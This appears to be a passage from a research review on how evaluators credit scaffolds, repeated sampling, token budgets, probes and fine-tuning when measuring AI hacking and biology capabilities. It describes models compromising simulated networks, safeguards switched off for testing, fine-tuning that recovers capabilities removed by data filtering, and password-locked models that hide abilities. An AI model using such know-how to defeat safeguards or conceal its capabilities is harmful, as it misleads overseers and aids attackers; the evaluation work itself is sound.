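The clearest examples of a scaffold doing work that a later model can do without it come from hacking. The first is Project Naptime, the Google toolkit that greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows. Glazunov and Brand (2024), who described the toolkit, also tested other models, and their results show that its benefit depended heavily on the model. Compared with their own rerun of the original test, GPT-4 Turbo gained 69 points on the first attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro gained 39, and GPT-3.5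 Turbo gained 3. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps.

Glazunov and Brand concluded that a model needs a certain level of ability to benefit from a richer environment. It has to request the right source code, write a working program, run it and interpret the result, and smaller models kept failing at one of these steps. But some of their trouble arose because the prompt never mentioned that the task involved exploiting a flaw. Adding one sentence to say so raised Gemini 1.5 Flash from 26% to 72% when it had 20 attempts, so missing information again explained much of what looked like a lack of ability.

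By February 2026, Anthropic no longer used a special toolkit for similar work. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a virtual machine with ordinary utilities and standard analysis tools. They gave it no instructions for using the tools and no custom scaffold with advice about finding flaws. By then, Anthropic had found and validated more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software, some of them decades old.

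This comparison with Naptime is uncontrolled, since the targets were different and nobody ran an older model in the same setup. Opus 4.6 still had a debugger and could run programs, two of the main things Naptime supplied, and both the model and human researchers checked the findings afterwards. But the specialists' packaging of those tools and their guidance on how to use them had become unnecessary.

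**Attacks on networks.** In June 2025, Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University described Incalmo, a toolkit that turns a model's general instructions into the specific commands that carry them out. They tested six models on ten simulated networks, most with 25 to 50 machines and none with active defenders. With Incalmo, the models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four. Without it, no model completed an attack, and only Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, extracted even a single file. The developers had built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, so part of the success is due to people who knew what the models would face.

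A later comparison from Anthropic used a simulation of the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax. Sonnet 3.5 succeeded with the Incalmo toolkit, but with only a command line and standard security software it stopped before finding its targets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the attack without Incalmo in two of five trials. It identified a well-known flaw and reproduced an existing method of exploiting it, steps that Incalmo had previously done for the model.

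Anthropic suggests that Sonnet 3.5 already had the strategic reasoning but lacked the technical knowledge. This may overstate the older model's reasoning, because Incalmo offers a short list of high-level actions, and choosing the next one from a sensible list is easier than working out which actions an attack requires.

The change was also far from complete. *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Sonnet 4.5 succeeds without the Incalmo toolkit on "a minority of the networks". On five of the nine ranges in Anthropic's comparison, the model made no meaningful progress without it. AISI has since observed a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, carrying out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when directed to, but that does not show how much a toolkit would still help.

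Ordinary coding shows a similar pattern. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published scores for the same models in different scaffolds. Among 2024 models, GPT-4o's scores range from 23% to 39% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 34% to 54%. Scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together range only from 73% to 78%, and with Opus 4.5, mini-SWE-agent comes within a point of OpenHands despite being much simpler. The narrowing is probably exaggerated, because the scores come from different teams and the newer models have fewer scaffolds in the comparison and less room to improve.

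One likely cause is that developers now train models on records of agents at work. Qin and colleagues tracked their own base model through training, and its success rate on SWE-Bench Verified rose from 10.15% to 27.30% during the stage that first included such records. That stage also taught the model to handle longer texts, so the records may not account for all of the gain.

An evaluator who tracks progress with only one scaffold can miss this kind of change. An old model with Incalmo already succeeds on the Equifax simulation, so a test that always includes the toolkit can show little improvement. A test with only a command line shows a rise from zero to two successes in five attempts. That rise matters a great deal when deciding whether to publish weights, because an attacker no longer has to find or build the toolkit. The toolkit result is more useful for forecasting, because it showed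 in 2025 that a model could do everything except the technical work the toolkit handled.

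## Repeated attempts and best-of-n sampling

Letting an agent try each task more than once can raise its score, even with the same weights and tools. How much credit the model deserves for the increase depends on how someone finds the successful attempt among the failures. A reliable check can make even a very unreliable agent look capable, in which case part of the credit belongs to the check.

### Counting any success

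Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a task on 2% of attempts will fail 100 times in a row with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%. Its pass@100 is therefore about 87%.

Evaluators don't know p, and putting the observed success rate into this formula gives an answer that is too low on average. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, use a standard estimator that avoids the problem. If c of m runs succeed, then

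pass@k ≈ 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no success. For example, AISI reported in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 completed the cyber range "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, in an experiment that allowed up to 100 million tokens. There are 252 ways to choose five of those ten runs, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. Ten runs make this a very rough estimate. If the true success rate were 15%, which is compatible with three successes in ten, pass@5 would be only 56%.

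Pass@k scores with different values of k aren't comparable, and developers have used from 12 to 30 attempts in hacking tests. Two models with the same average success rate can also have very different pass@k scores. Suppose one model solves each of 100 tasks on 2% of attempts, while another solves two tasks every time and the rest never. Both average 2% on a single attempt, but pass@100 is 87% for the first and 2% for the second. *ExplorationBench* (2026) points out that pass@n can exceed the score of every run the agent made, because it combines successes from different runs.

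Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, treat pass@k as an optimistic bound and suggest also reporting a pessimistic one, pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a pass^10 of 35%. In 60,000 runs they collected on SWE-Bench Verified, with three models and two scaffolds, they found that a score based on one run per task could shift by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used.

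### Choosing one attempt

In best-of-n sampling, a selector rates n answers or actions and keeps the one it rates highest. If the selector always recognises a correct answer, the success rate is the same as pass@n. The 2% model has an 87% chance of giving at least one correct answer in 100 attempts, so with this selector it would succeed 87% of the time. A user who can't tell which answers are correct would have to pick blindly from the same 100 answers and would be right only 2% of the time.

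Most selectors fall in between. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) gives the example of a question that a model answers correctly 30% of the time. The selector's ratings of right and wrong answers overlap, so best-of-n stays below 80% even with a large n. With a perfect selector, ten attempts would be enough to reach 97%. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), accuracy with trained selectors tends to level off or fall somewhere between 64 and 256 attempts. It can fall because a larger set of wrong answers is more likely to include one that the selector rates very highly.

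The selector contributes at most log₂(n) bits of information by picking one of n answers. Equivalently, 1 − (1 − p)^n is never greater than np, so selection can multiply the success rate by at most n. For the 2% model with 100 attempts, the limit is 6.6 bits. The actual gain, from 2% to 87%, is log₂(0.87/0.02), or about 5.4 bits.

The limiting case is a program that guesses four-digit PINs at random. Each guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, but with a perfect verifier and 50,000 guesses, the program succeeds more than 99% of the time. The program deserves no credit because all 13.3 bits in the PIN came from the verifier. Harding and Sharadin's random-token program, which would eventually print the right flag, is a similar case.

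The same arithmetic can also count in a model's favour by ruling out lucky guessing. A flag of 20 random hexadecimal characters holds 80 bits. If an agent finds it within 100 attempts, selection can account for fewer than 7 of those bits, and the rest must come from the agent's work on the task. This doesn't divide the credit between the model and the scaffold. The arithmetic also shows which tests are unsuitable for repeated attempts. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because an agent that can keep submitting answers could eventually guess the right option.

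### Google DeepMind's bits of help

In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a calculation of this kind to estimate how far an agent was from success. Their tasks tested whether an AI system could sustain itself without human help, such as by setting up an email account or a Bitcoin wallet. The models are long out of date, but the method addressed a problem that evaluators still have, since a score of zero doesn't show whether a model nearly succeeded or had no chance. In a talk, *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a DeepMind researcher explained that the number of bits of help an agent needs should change fairly smoothly from model to model, so DeepMind could plot it and predict when a model would pass unaided.

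The evaluators first divided each task into milestones, ran the agent ten times from the start of each one, and combined the results into an estimate for the whole task. If the agent failed all ten runs at a milestone, they switched to expert best-of-n. Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, a public reimplementation, describes the procedure. At each step the model proposes 16 actions, which the software lists from most to least probable. A human expert then selects one that makes progress. Selecting action number i costs

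log₂(i(i + 1)) bits

which is 1 bit for the first action on the list, 2.6 for the second and 8.1 for the sixteenth. Each step therefore contributes a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)), and multiplying these over all the steps gives the estimated chance that the agent would succeed alone. The formula isn't arbitrary: the series 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … adds up to exactly 1, so it acts as a fixed guess about where on the list the useful action will be.

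That guess can be badly wrong. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, compared both methods with success rates they had measured directly, mostly using GPT-4o. The expert method underestimated the success rate on every task, and its estimates had little relation to the true rates. If every action the model proposes would work, the expert's choice of the first one still counts as 1 bit and halves the estimate. A 20-step task that the agent could hardly fail would then get an estimate of about one in a million.

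The milestone method did better but also tended to underestimate. When Højmark and colleagues graded only the final answer, the true success rate fell outside the method's margin of error on seven of ten tasks, because agents can succeed without passing every milestone in the expected order. Underestimates are dangerous because they make a model look further from success than it is. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) recounts that Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra failed every run at all four milestones of a task called "Implement paper", and that DeepMind reported an upper bound below one in 2,700 for completing it. Forty failures are real evidence of inability, but such a low bound also depends on the assumption that an agent has to pass those four milestones in turn.

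### Who checks the answer

DeepMind's expert supplied knowledge that an agent working alone would lack. Evaluators who use any other verifier also need to ask whether an attacker would have access to it.

Sometimes the environment shows whether an attempt worked. For example, an attacker can see without help that a command has opened a locked server. But an attacker with a hard question has no answer key to check the answers against, so on the bounded-help reading of "can", a score that relies on the evaluator's key overstates what the attacker could do.

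A reward model, which is trained to rate answers, belongs to the scaffold. Someone has to collect ratings to train it, as METR did for the selector in its 2024 experiment, so part of the credit for the result belongs to the knowledge in those ratings. An attacker may or may not be able to obtain an equivalent. But if the model being tested picks its own best answer, it deserves credit for the whole result, because it has only used more tokens, much as it would by reasoning for longer.

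Verifiers also make mistakes, and repeated attempts give them more chances to accept a wrong answer. If a verifier accepts a fraction f of wrong answers, the chance of at least one false success in n independent wrong attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^n. With f = 1% and 100 attempts, that chance is 63%. McFadyen and colleagues checked for this error by having two stronger models re-mark a sample of the Humanity's Last Exam answers that GPT-4o-mini had marked. GPT-4o-mini had accepted only 1 of the 2,186 wrong answers in the sample. At that rate, false successes could add at most about half a percentage point with 10 attempts and 5 percentage points with 100.

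### Exploits and biological protocols

Hacking suits repeated attempts unusually well. Wei and colleagues explain that attackers usually know at once when they have succeeded, because the exploit gives unauthorised access or reveals hidden data. There may also be enough money at stake to pay for many failures. They gave an imagined attacker only 8 hours on one H100 graphics processor and no outside help. The attacker could retry, allow longer runs, revise the prompt, retrain the model on its own successes or have it rewrite its workflow. With this budget, the performance of Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a 2024 model, on 36 capture-the-flag tasks rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline. Retries helped considerably, though each attempt added less than the one before.

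Biological protocols lack this kind of built-in check. To find out whether one works, someone has to carry it out in a laboratory, which takes time, materials and skill. If the experiment fails, the fault may lie with the instructions or with the person following them. The DeepMind talk describes an OpenAI study in which biology experts had to judge plans that people wrote with and without a language model. If an evaluator generated 100 protocols and reported the one that such experts liked best, the score would partly reflect the experts' knowledge. An amateur with the same 100 protocols would have to pick blindly. A trained biologist could at least throw out the worst ones, so repeated sampling probably helps experts more than beginners.

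Evidence from harmless tests is consistent with this. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that extra computing power helps most where agents can check their own work, by running code or testing an exploit, and suggests it may help less where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy. That may be why extra computing power barely helped on HealthBench, the medical test that McFadyen and colleagues used.

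### Targets that cannot be reset

Even a perfect verifier is of limited use if the first failure changes the target. Wei and colleagues distinguish environments that an attacker can reset or copy from those where the effects of earlier attempts persist, and they set k to 1 for the second type. Someone looking for a flaw in a program on their own computer can start again as often as they like, but a login page may lock the account after several wrong passwords, and a website may block the attacker's address. If "The Last Ones" were a real network that reacted in this way, the relevant figure for GPT-5.5 would be its 30% success rate with one attempt rather than its 92% with five.

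Attackers can get around this limit by studying the target, building a copy of it and practising on the copy, as Wei and colleagues describe. Criminals with no particular target in mind can also move on to another victim. An agent that attacks 100 similar companies once each, with a 2% chance of success each time, would break into two of them on average. The inability to reset therefore protects a particular target much better than it protects companies in general.

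*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested attacking agents on networks with and without AI agents as defenders. The attackers succeeded 41–100% of the time against passive networks and 0–55% of the time against defended ones. The defenders could do more than punish failed attempts, so this drop doesn't isolate the effect of losing the ability to retry without penalty. It is still a good reason not to apply pass@k results from a passive range to a defended network.

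### With and without feedback

McFadyen and colleagues also measured the value of a verifier in their June 2026 study of token budgets. They ran all six models, from Claude Opus 4 to GPT-5.4, on all five tests under two feedback conditions, with five runs per task in each condition. An agent could submit up to 999 answers in a run. In one condition, the scaffold reported whether each answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and a fully correct answer ended the run. In the other, the scaffold confirmed only that the answer had been saved. In both, it then prompted the agent to refine the answer or try a different approach. A run also ended if the agent submitted the same answer three times in a row.

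The gains from the first submission to the best result, averaged over the six models, were:

| Test | Token budget per run | Gain with feedback | Gain without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 25.2 points | 9.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 16.0 points | 12.7 points |
| HealthBench | 10 million | 15.7 points | 12.7 points |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 12.4 points | 8.4 points |
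| FrontierMath | 10 million | 7.5 points | 5.3 points |

Feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on the first two tests. The effect was by far the largest on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions. The agents had no tools for that test and no way to check their answers, so the feedback came entirely from the answer key. On software tests, agents can run their own code, which may be why being told the result helped less.

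The 9.3 points without feedback still overstate what a user would get, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct. In effect, they still used the answer key to select an answer, but after the run instead of during it. When they scored only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most of the tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. There was no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that reached a correct answer kept it. A small pilot suggested that using a language model to select the answer could recover much of the loss on some tests.

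They also compared one long run with ten shorter ones using the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the tokens raised the success rate from 42% to 61%, provided that someone could recognise the correct answer. The gain was only 3 to 6 points on the two software tests and FrontierMath, where the agent has to build on its earlier work. Newer models generally gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, the three newest did better with one long run, but that result comes from only 12 tasks.

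### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A high pass@k can hide progress. If a new model solves a task on 60% of attempts and the old one solved it on 2%, pass@100 rises only from 87% to nearly 100%. McFadyen and colleagues therefore divide the differences between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two separate runs. For the tasks within its reach, reliability is the share of runs that succeed, and efficiency is the number of output tokens a solution takes.

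Newer models had greater reach on all six tests in this analysis, including AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, and greater reliability on all but HealthBench. They used fewer tokens on four of the six. In the fitted trends for the capture-the-flag tasks, with 50 million tokens per run, reach rose by about 49 percentage points and reliability by about 22 between models from April 2025 and April 2026. Newer models needed roughly a quarter as many output tokens for a solution on these tasks, or 40% as many on the ones that every model could solve.

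Requiring two successes is a sensible way to exclude flukes, but it also excludes some tasks that an attacker could complete. If a model solves a task on 2% of attempts, the chance of at least two successes in five runs is less than 1%. An attacker with a verifier and 100 attempts would probably succeed.

At the other extreme, some models no longer need retries on tasks that were recently out of reach. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from its hardest range, which has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted route through the network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of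 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. A setup error gave the model a head start, and nobody was defending the network. This result is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but even at that rate pass@k adds little to the result of a single attempt.

### Larger budgets for hacking tasks

An evaluator can also use extra tokens to make a single attempt longer. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project with the AI security company Irregular, raised the limit to 50 million tokens per attempt. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. The average attempt cost about $10 and none cost more than $60, so attackers could easily afford the larger budget.

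Time horizons change even more. Using data on models released up to April 2026, AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens frontier models' 80% time horizon on its capture-the-flag tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The direction of this change is much clearer than its size, because the 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one. AISI said in May 2026 that the longest task in the suite takes a human expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more.

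Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the token budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. This is partly because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that an agent typically uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so a small budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

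Cyber ranges show the same pattern over a longer period. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne et al., 2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the 32-step corporate network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and the best run completed 22 steps. On a second range, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of 7 steps. A few months later, with the same 100-million-token limit, a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10.

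### Does the ability to use a large budget belong to the model?

The case for crediting the model starts from comparisons in which only the model changes. AISI gave older and newer models the same type of scaffold and the same large budgets, and the newer models used the budgets better. On "The Last Ones", Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early while several later models kept making progress. Folkerts and colleagues note that raising a token limit takes no particular technical skill. So on the difference-making reading, the model gets the credit for turning extra tokens into extra steps. The same is true on the bounded-help reading, as long as an attacker could afford the budget.

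The first argument against crediting the model is that runs of up to 50 million tokens depend on AISI's scaffold to summarise older parts of the record. AISI acknowledges that it can't say exactly how much the scaffold and the model each contributed. But in McFadyen's version of this feature, the model writes the summaries and the scaffold only decides when. A poor model would write poor summaries and lose track of the task, which is a reason to give the model a good part of the credit in AISI's runs too.

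A more basic objection is that a rising curve doesn't prove ability, since the program that guesses PINs also succeeds more often as its budget grows. To answer this, an evaluator can check whether one long run beats many short ones with the same total number of tokens. An agent that learns from its mistakes and builds on partial progress should do better with one long run, while the PIN program should do equally well either way. The newest models' results on FrontierMath provide a little evidence of this kind, but the same comparison on cyber ranges would be more informative.

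The ability to use a large budget seems to belong mostly to the model, but a score at one budget depends on both the model and the budget. AISI recommends publishing the whole curve of scores against budget and is trying to define minimum informative budgets. In a July note on measuring ability, METR (2026) similarly treats an agent's score as a function of what someone spends on it, with best-of-n as one way to spend the money. METR reviews a measure that divides the cost of a single attempt by its probability of success, which gives the expected cost of a success when attempts are independent. At $10 per attempt and a 2% success rate, that comes to $500, which many criminals could afford. This assumes that they can recognise a success and that each failure leaves the target unchanged. Without a verifier, they would get 50 answers for their $500 but couldn't tell which of them, if any, was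 right.

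## Trained readouts and fine-tuning

The methods described so far leave a model's weights unchanged and judge the model by the text it writes. Anyone with access to the weights can also train a small component to extract information from the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, or train the model itself further. Either method can raise a score a lot, but both usually need examples labeled with the right answers, so some of the measured ability may come from this added training rather than from the original model.

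### How a linear probe works

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for that token, often several thousand of them, called activations. A linear probe, the simplest kind of trained readout, is a weighted sum of these numbers. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can tell vulnerable code from safe code:

1. The evaluator runs the model on several thousand code samples that experts have already labelled "vulnerable" or "safe", and saves the activations h from one layer at the end of each sample.
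2. A fitting program chooses weights w and a constant b so that the sum w·h + b is positive for vulnerable samples and negative for safe ones, as far as possible.
3. The evaluator applies the same w and b to new samples and counts how often the sum gives the right label.

Training the probe doesn't change the model's weights. Suppose the probe labels 90% of the new samples correctly, while the model gets only 55% right when asked in words. The model may distinguish vulnerable code internally but fail to express this in its answers, or the probe may have learned to recognise vulnerable code from the experts' labels, using the activations only as a detailed copy of the text.

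In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve everything about the input. They compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials.

### Control tasks and untrained networks

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is the control task, which has the same inputs and possible answers as the real task, but with the correct answers assigned at random. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "the" might always count as a verb. A probe can do well on this only by memorising a label for each word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the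 control task.

They tested several probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

All three perform equally well on the real task. But the large neural network memorised random labels almost as well as it learned real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

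In the code example, the evaluator could give each software project a random label and train the probe to predict it. Suppose the original probe scores 90% on the real task and 80% on this control, while a simpler one scores 86% and 56%. The simpler probe is less accurate but has a selectivity of 30 points instead of 10. Its result is better evidence about the model, because the probe is much less able to succeed by recognising which project a sample came from.

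A companion baseline is to train the same probe on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's word-level component and replaced the layers that process context with untrained ones. A linear probe scored 96.3% on this network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. On accuracy alone, training seems to have added almost nothing to that layer. However, selectivity was 20.6 points for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer. They attribute this difference to individual words being easier to identify from the untrained network's activations, which the probe can use as a shortcut. An evaluator who ran only one of these checks could draw the wrong conclusion.

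Selectivity can understate a model's contribution to a probe's result. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probing method that scored 74.5% on the control task, only about 20 points below its score on the real task. By this measure it was the least selective method, although another test in the same paper indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the control score reflects only what the probe itself can learn. If a model's activations make words easy to identify, they also make random labels easier to memorise, so subtracting the control score removes some of the credit due to the model. Selectivity is therefore useful for catching a probe that could have learned the task alone, but it doesn't measure the model's share of the result.

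Researchers still use control tasks, and adapt them to the shortcuts a probe seems likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would produce a correct answer when inserted into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, and a probe could score well just by detecting position, so the control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. The average margin was 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B (both from 2024), on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

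### Information the model does not use

Even a highly selective probe shows only that information is present in the activations, and the later layers may not use it. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified what kinds of outside help a user's request called for before the model generated any text. They got three separate labels right at once for 94% of requests. The paper separately measures whether models can state these labels when asked, because success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, an evaluator has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

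Whether a model can itself use the information it encodes matters less to an attacker who has the weights. Someone using the model through a company's servers sees only its text, so they can't get information that never affects the text. Someone who has downloaded the model can attach a probe to read that information, even if the model couldn't have used it. The probe still counts as help, and to build it the attacker mainly needs labelled examples. It also works only for the kind of question it was fitted for, so a probe that recognises vulnerable code can't write an exploit.

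### Biological models with filtered training data

Evo 2 is a model trained to predict DNA sequences, much as a language model predicts text. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data so that the published weights would be less useful to someone trying to make a dangerous virus. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested whether outsiders could recover the capabilities this filtering was meant to remove. They measured how well the version with 7 billion weights predicted the genetic sequences of human viruses, the effects of mutations and the lethality of influenza strains in mice.

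The mutation score is a rank correlation with laboratory measurements, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Evo 2 as released, using its own output | 0.034 |
| Evo 2 after fine-tuning on virus sequences, using its own output | 0.164 |
| Linear probe on Evo 2 as released | 0.159 |
| Linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model | about 0.10 |

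The fine-tuning took about 29 hours on one H100 GPU and brought Evo 2 close to a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. The probe needed no fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues conclude that the filtered model's activations already contained knowledge relevant to misuse.

The last row of the table weakens that conclusion. Llama was not trained on DNA sequences, yet a probe on it reached almost two thirds of the score. The probes learned from 5,600 labelled mutations taken from the same 14 experiments as the test data, so they could learn a good deal without help from the model's training. Evo 2's advantage over Llama is better evidence that Evo 2's training contributed something, but this might be general knowledge about DNA rather than about viruses in particular. A probe on an untrained copy of Evo 2 would have been a closer comparison, since Llama also differs in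 its design and how it splits up its input.

The result for lethality is similar. With only 37 labelled examples, the best layer of Evo 2 gave a correlation of 0.46, compared with about 0.26 for Llama. Reporting the best of many layers inflates both correlations, though probably not enough to explain the difference.

Fine-tuning also helped Evo 2 predict the sequences of virus species left out of the new training data, but mainly when the data included close relatives. After fine-tuning that took less than an hour of computing, it predicted a held-out species about as well as harmless DNA. When Wei and colleagues held out a whole genus, the next level up in biological classification, predictions improved by about 20% in one virus family and not significantly in another. If the model already had a general understanding of these viruses that fine-tuning merely brought out, its predictions for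 distant relatives should have improved more, so the fine-tuning data probably taught it something new.

None of these scores is high. Wei and colleagues describe the correlations for mutations as modest and say that people could not readily exploit the model for harm in its current state. Their results still show that an attacker can defeat filtering with few resources, at least if they have data on closely related viruses.

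### Eliciting and teaching

Evaluators have long had trouble telling whether further training brings out an ability or creates one. For example, METR found that post-training added about 26 points to GPT-4's score, but this doesn't show how much of the skill was there before. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model exhibits a capability if it performs the task well, and possesses it if it would do so with some reasonable prompt. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the capability itself. Telling a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not.

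Training data can serve the same role as the dictionary. Four translated sentences are too few to teach French, so if training on them makes a model translate well, the model must already have had most of the ability. Training on four million sentences might create that ability from scratch. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) turns this intuition into a measurement.

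Their method uses the cost of an answer in bits. If a model gives the correct answer a probability p, the cost is −log₂ p, so an answer with a probability of one quarter costs 2 bits and a certain one costs nothing. During fine-tuning, the evaluator records the cost of each example just before the model trains on it. Excess description length (EDL) is the total of these costs minus what the same number of fresh examples would cost the finished model:

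EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L(θ*)

Here ℓ is the loss on answer yᵢ to question xᵢ, θᵢ₋₁ is the weights before training on example i, n is the number of examples, and L(θ*) is the average loss per test question with the final weights. The result estimates how much information the model has absorbed from the training data and can use on new questions.

Suppose two models start by guessing on four-option questions, with a loss of 2 bits per question, and both end at 0.2 bits after 1,000 training examples. The first reaches 0.2 bits after five examples and stays there, so its EDL is 5 × (2 − 0.2), or 9 bits. The second improves steadily, so its loss averages 1.1 bits during training and its EDL is 1,000 × (1.1 − 0.2), or 900 bits. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but the second absorbed a hundred times as much information from the data.

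EDL is small when training surfaces an existing ability, because training only has to select which of the model's abilities to use. Nine bits are enough to pick one option out of 512, but not to store a large body of new facts. A small EDL is good evidence of elicitation only when it comes with a large improvement in performance. Training on random labels also gives an EDL near zero, because nothing the model learns helps with new questions.

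### Where the line blurs

Donoway and colleagues point out that many tasks require a particular format as well as an ability, and that models usually learn the format first. Early training can therefore look like elicitation even when the ability itself has to be taught. They recommend scoring only the answer, not the words around it.

EDL also depends on the training method. A different learning rate can change EDL even when the model and data stay the same, so comparisons need the same procedure throughout. The theory covers training on correct answers but not reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This is a serious gap for dangerous capability evaluations because developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train agents.

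EDL also averages over all the test questions, so a learned rule that saves 1 bit on 1% of questions adds only about 0.01 bits per question. An evaluator who used a broad biology test could therefore miss that training had taught one rare and dangerous skill. A narrower test would avoid this, but the evaluator would have to know which skill to look for.

There is also no sharp boundary between teaching a model an ability and eliciting one it already has. Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching models multiplication in a different notation reduced the information needed for the target task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. It also turned a pattern typical of teaching into one typical of elicitation. A model can evidently have part of an ability, and it then needs less training than if it had none of it but more than if it had all of it.

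### How few examples and parameters are enough

*Bits That Count* applies EDL to several families of models on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had an ability, a single training example sometimes brought out much of its best performance. Teaching a model a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

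Another way to limit what training can add is to let it change only a few of the model's weights, or parameters. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the difference in performance between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands recovered 95%. Language models typically have billions of parameters, so the original model must already have had nearly all of what the task required.

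A small number of parameters doesn't rule out teaching. A hundred 16-bit parameters could in principle hold 1,600 bits, more than the slow learner absorbed in the invented example. Donoway and colleagues note that training rarely approaches such limits. They report that limited-parameter methods begin to fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and above 1 bit per parameter for teaching, but they have no theory that explains these thresholds.

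Evaluators can use these findings to assign credit, though the evidence so far comes from harmless tasks. If training a few parameters on a few examples produces the ability, most of the credit belongs to the model, and most people with the weights could do the same. If it takes a large specialist dataset, much of the credit belongs to whoever assembled the data.

### Abilities hidden behind a password

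To check whether an elicitation method works, an evaluator needs a model whose hidden ability is already known. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues built such models by training a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the ability without the password, and could compare the result with the score with the password.

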